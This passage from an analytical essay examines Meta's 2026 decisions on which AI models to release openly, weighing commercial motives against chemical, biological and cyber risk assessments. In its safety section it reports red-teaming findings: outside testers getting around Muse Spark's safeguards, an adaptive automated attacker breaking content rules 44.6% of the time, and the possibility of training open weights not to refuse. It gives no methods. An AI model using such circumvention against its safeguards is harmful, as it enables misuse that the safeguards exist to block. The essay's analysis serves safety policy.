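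Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, was sceptical of the philosophy. He judged Meta's open models "best understood as a distribution strategy for hardware the company does not control", meaning a way to get Meta's AI onto other companies' computers. He also noted that the essay came with policy requests for Washington and a plan for an independent board to govern model releases. The board could restrain Zuckerberg, who had settled the Llama 2 question himself, but people who build on Meta's models would still depend on someone else's decision.

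Muse Glimmer is just as useful even if Patience is right about the motive, because anyone can adapt it and sell the result without Meta's permission. The motive matters more for predicting what Meta will do next, since a company that publishes models to win distribution may stop once it has enough.

### Closed at the top, open below

Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, and Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights. About a week later, Zuckerberg said on the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them.

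On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, both closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* calls them the company's most capable models to date. Bell (2026), in *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, reported that Meta claims to have caught up with the leading labs. Outsiders can pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface, at about three times the price of Muse Spark 1.3 for input and nearly five times for output. Muse Wonder Full is not available through the interface. Both models have a feature called Active Memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. This feature brings Meta closer to the personal assistant described in Zuckerberg's letter.

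Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, and Wang stated the policy publicly. "Because of both safety and capabilities," he said, "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models." He added that Meta intended to keep releasing good open ones. This was the clearest official statement since the Times report fifteen months earlier, and it confirmed the substance of what the newspaper's two sources had said was under discussion.

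Constantin writes that Zuckerberg had said close to the opposite on the podcast. That seems a little unfair, because Zuckerberg was complaining about models that the public cannot use at all. He could consistently object to those while approving of selling access to a model, as Meta does with Muse Wonder. But selling access was never what LeCun meant by openness, and the essay's case against concentrated control is harder to reconcile with Wang's policy. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. A week after the launch, Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, still described Muse Wonder as a system Meta wanted to keep proprietary.

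### What Meta released as Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is the model Meta had promised in August, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta took more than nine weeks to release it, rather than a "few weeks", and in that time released both the model's successor and Muse Wonder. The open version also differs slightly from the closed one, because Meta gave it extra safety training to work without the filters on Meta's own services.

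Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) puts the model's size at 816 billion parameters, of which it uses only 42 billion, about 5%, for each token. This reduces computation, but the computer must still hold all the parameters in memory because different tokens need different ones. Meta ran the model on two linked Apple desktop computers with a combined memory of about a terabyte. That leaves little more than one byte for each parameter, so the weights have to be stored in a compact form.

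A university department or a small company can afford two top-end desktops, but LeCun's plan requires retraining the model, and retraining one of this size takes far more hardware than running it. A group without much money could rent the machines, or start from Muse Glimmer and accept a weaker assistant. Several companies also offer Muse Spark Open over the internet, which somewhat weakens Zuckerberg's point to investors that outsiders cannot use very big models.

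In its announcement, Meta says only that the licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026) gives the details in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue has exceeded $20 million over twelve months. By Riley's account, a large manufacturer or hospital group could use the model internally without such an agreement, however much it earned. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence bans military and critical infrastructure uses.

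These terms break the Open Source Initiative's rules in much the same ways as the Llama 2 licence does. The commercial limit will probably affect more businesses than the old one did, because very few companies had 700 million monthly users, while a moderately successful hosting business can pass $20 million in revenue.

This would not matter at first for most of the groups LeCun had in mind. A health ministry could adapt Muse Spark Open for its clinics without paying Meta. An Indian company might be free to sell online access to its own Hindi version while it was small, but then need Meta's agreement just as it began to compete with Meta's assistant.

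## The commercial and safety reasons for closing a model

In October 2026, Wang gave safety and capabilities as the reasons for keeping Meta's strongest models closed. In 2024, LeCun and Zuckerberg had both argued against closing models, saying that Meta lost no money by publishing its models and that doing so was safe, or at least safer than leaving AI to a few companies.

### LeCun's business argument

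LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Meta's business was to offer a service and fund it through advertising or business customers. His example was a small pizza restaurant that pays for an assistant to take orders on WhatsApp. Meta had to build a model for such customers anyway, so he thought it lost nothing by sharing it with others.

Fridman pointed out that competitors could use the same model to sell the same service, and asked whether Meta was betting that it would do a better job. LeCun said no, because Meta already had an enormous number of users and business customers and could make money from whatever it offered them. If outsiders built something on Llama that those customers wanted, Meta could buy it. Outsiders were also suggesting improvements to Llama 2.

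A company that publishes a model loses sales it would otherwise have made, and in 2024 Meta had few such sales to lose. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quoted that line a year later. He also expected AI companies to stay so evenly matched that publishing any one model would give away little. His other motive was defensive, since Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model in the same way.

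### Why sharing became more expensive

Training costs have risen greatly. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview published by Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before anyone had seen the new models, and asking Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" That money pays for data centres, which Meta can use for many models and other work, so the sum is not the cost of Muse Wonder.

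Higher costs count against LeCun's argument only if Meta now wants its models to earn back some of that money directly, because Meta has spent it whether or not it releases the models. That seems likely, but it is an inference, since Wang did not mention cost.

Meta also has more to lose by publishing its models than it did with Llama 4, when it was behind its competitors and had little to give away. Lambert ranks the Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Zuckerberg had already told investors in July 2025 that publishing the largest models might mainly help competitors, but it is again an inference that this concern led Meta to keep Muse Wonder closed.

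The leading companies are still close together in Lambert's ranking, though, much as Zuckerberg predicted in 2024. Publishing Muse Wonder would therefore give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google little they don't already have. It would help the companies trailing them, including the Chinese developers of open models and any business that wanted to host Muse Wonder more cheaply than Meta does.

The base model is probably the most valuable part of an open release. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted, and attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. If a better base model also makes later training more effective, it becomes more useful to the groups LeCun wanted to help, and Meta loses more by giving it away.

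Of the reasons for closing a model, income from selling access has the clearest evidence. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) notes that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, while Meta's competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. Meta has since started selling access too. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that the model was available to outside developers through an API. Meta also sells access to Muse Wonder through an API, and plans to offer it first to subscribers in its consumer app. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay contrasted Meta with companies that sell access to closed models, but that distinction was already hard to sustain.

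Once Meta sells access to its models, anyone else who hosts the weights competes with it, which is presumably why the Muse Spark Open licence requires larger hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Meta. Lambert says other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of hosting revenue. A company can therefore publish a model and still collect some of the income, which weakens the commercial reason for closing it. The company would still lose the customers who download the model and run it themselves.

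LeCun's claim that sharing cost Meta nothing was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer holds for Meta's best model. Sharing became expensive because of a business Meta chose to enter, even though it still had the advertising income that LeCun thought would pay for open models.

### Muse Spark's risk assessment

The safety reason rests mainly on one assessment. In April 2026, alongside Muse Spark, Meta published new rules for releasing powerful models, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. It replaced the Frontier AI Framework, which Meta had described as a first iteration. A commentary on the older rules, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, took them to mean that Meta would not publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities but might still offer it through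 an API.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes tests of the model's scientific knowledge and its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work and help with the difficult steps in making a weapon. The testers could not rule out that a public release would materially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so they rated the model without safeguards "high risk" in that area. The rating is precautionary and does not show that the model could help anyone carry out an attack.

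Meta's rules allowed a release only if safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta made the model refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who kept trying to misuse it, and monitored long-term behaviour for signs of a threat. With these safeguards, Meta rated the risk acceptable for use in its own assistant.

The model got the lower rating for cyberattacks and loss of control. It was well behind its competitors at hacking. In one standard test, it solved 65.4% of the challenges, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

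Wang told Bloomberg that Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary after early training revealed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. He said the company's earlier open approach no longer suited its most advanced models.

This reason is coherent, because a model can be acceptable as a hosted service but too risky as a download. Two of the safeguards involve monitoring users, which Meta cannot do when people run the model on their own computers. The refusal figures also do not apply to a downloaded model. Muse Spark scored 98% on one test of refusing dangerous biology requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and much lower scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Meta ran that test on the deployed system with its outside protections, not on the bare model.

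A company that hosts its own model can also fix flaws after release. Before launch, outside testers found a handful of ways to get around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant. More fixes were probably needed, because an automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation got the model to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time. If Meta had published the weights, it could have offered an improved version, but it could not have recalled or updated the copies people already had. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the model not to refuse requests.

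None of this proves that safety was the deciding reason. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, four months before Meta published its assessment, that Wang favoured closed models. Someone who already wanted to close the model for commercial reasons would also have welcomed the assessment's findings.

### The test of Muse Spark Open

Six months after the launch, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, an updated version of the model it had called unsuitable for open release. Either the model or Meta's assessment of the risk must have changed.

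Meta points to the extra safety training it gave the open version. It also assessed the model under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and the model met the thresholds for release. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends that anyone deploying the model add their own guardrails, but someone planning to misuse it would not do so.

Some observers suspected that the extra training had damaged the model. Lambert thinks it lowered the model's score by about one point on a widely used index of model performance. If he is right, this kind of safety training reduces performance only slightly, so it is hard to see why Meta would not do it for every open model, although how well it works is a separate question.

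Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon" but does not appear to have published one by early December, seven weeks later. Its report on the original Muse Spark, which runs to more than 150 pages, is dated less than three weeks after that model's launch. The delay matters because the October announcement leaves out the most useful facts, which are whether the model was still high-risk before safeguards and how much of the safety training survives when someone deliberately tries to remove it. The risk with safeguards in place is the relevant measure for a hosted model, but for an open model, the risk after a determined person has removed them is at least as important.

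Meta may have found a way to make the safeguards much harder to remove. It may have decided that publishing Muse Spark 1.2 added little danger because stronger Chinese models were already available to download. The commercial cost may also have fallen, since Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the public evidence does not show how much each one mattered. Muse Glimmer was an easier decision because it is far smaller and its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, appears to put its chemical and biological risk at moderate or lower.

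Wang's reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed do not make clear whether the concern is safety or commercial value. "Capabilities" could mean that the model is too capable to release safely, or too valuable to give away. Kitson reports Wang's two reasons as "security and performance", and "performance" sounds more like commercial value. Wang's rule also depends on how a model ranks among Meta's models, not directly on its measured risk. The rule would generally keep Meta's best model closed even if that model were harmless, and it would not by itself prevent Meta from releasing a dangerous model once Meta had a better one. More capable models tend to be riskier, so rank is a rough guide to danger, but it is a much better guide to commercial value.

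Kitson suggests that the European Union's AI Act gives companies a further incentive to publish the weaker model, because it exempts open source models from some documentation requirements. But the exemption covers only truly open source models that pose no systemic risk, so a very large model with commercial limits in its licence may well not qualify.

### Search engines, laboratories and the printing press

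LeCun did not think this kind of risk justified closing a model. He told Fridman that a language model would not help someone make a chemical or biological weapon if they already had a search engine and a library. Even with instructions, he said, building such a weapon is much harder than people suppose, and a language model would not help with that.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Someone who agrees could accept some additional risk from open models, but how much would depend on how bad the worst misuse could be.

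The best direct test of his claim about search engines came two years later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The participants then attempted real laboratory tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to work with viruses. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

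This supports LeCun fairly well, particularly on the gap between having instructions and being able to follow them, but it doesn't prove that the models were useless. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers later estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. So few people in either group finished that the trial could also have missed a modest improvement in the main result.

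The trial involved beginners in the summer of 2025, so it is weaker evidence about people with some scientific training and no direct evidence about the much stronger models released since. Developers have also become more worried. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Meta reached much the same conclusion about Muse Spark.

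Developers mostly test what a model can answer, while Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do with the answers. A model can do extremely well on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting and still be little help to someone who cannot handle the equipment. LeCun was probably right about the models of 2024, but his claim needs a new trial with those of late 2026.

LeCun has not softened his position. In his 2026 speech at the United Nations, he compared limiting access to AI with restricting the printing press. The comparison fits his main worry well, since rulers who controlled the presses could control what people read. It fits weapons less well, because Meta's testers were concerned about practical help that a book cannot give, such as suggesting why a particular experiment failed.

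Zuckerberg defended open models differently in his 2024 essay, arguing that they would be safer against accidental harm because many people could examine them. He expected governments and large companies to counter deliberate misuse because they could run the same models on far more computers than a small group of criminals could. His second argument is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use a model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. It is weaker for biology, because having more computers does not let a government make and distribute a vaccine overnight.

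### How much risk an open model adds

The strongest case against open weights holds even if misuse is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can neither monitor nor recall open-weight models, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. A company that wrongly keeps a model closed can correct the mistake by publishing it later, so it has good reason to wait when tests are inconclusive and the possible harm is a biological attack.

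A model may become more dangerous after its release, as people connect it to new tools or learn to get better results from it. Those who assess it at release have to allow for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Defenders of open models reply that only the marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other open ones. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing this risk by asking what the threat is, how serious it would be without open models, what defences already exist and how much an open model would change. They found that the research available at the time was not good enough to answer these questions for most kinds of misuse.

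This is the right comparison, I think most people on either side would agree, but the answer changes with every release.

In its own tests, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the difficult steps in making a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tasks, and the best of the three scored 53.3. On the biological tasks, one open model scored 56.3 to Muse Spark's 50, and the two tied at 92 on practical execution. If only the risk added beyond these open models counts, the case for keeping Muse Spark closed was weaker than its "high risk" rating suggests, at least in biology.

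Critics can answer that this reasoning lets the danger grow without anyone being responsible for it. Each company can say that its model is only slightly more capable than the last open one, but after ten such releases the total increase could be large. Releasing the open model that matched Muse Spark may itself have been a mistake.

Keeping a model closed also delays the spread of its capabilities for a limited time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. This delay is useful if governments and companies use it to improve their defences, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If they do not, open models still reach the same capability, and people who wanted to build on the closed model for good purposes have waited with no benefit to safety.

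Marginal risk gave Meta a reasonable safety case for treating its two October releases differently. Muse Spark Open was behind Chinese models that anyone could already download, so publishing it probably added little risk, provided that its biological capabilities also lagged behind theirs. By Lambert's account, Muse Wonder was ahead of every open model, so publishing it could have added much more. The case for keeping Muse Wonder closed would weaken as open models caught up, but Wang's policy did not commit Meta to publishing it when they did.
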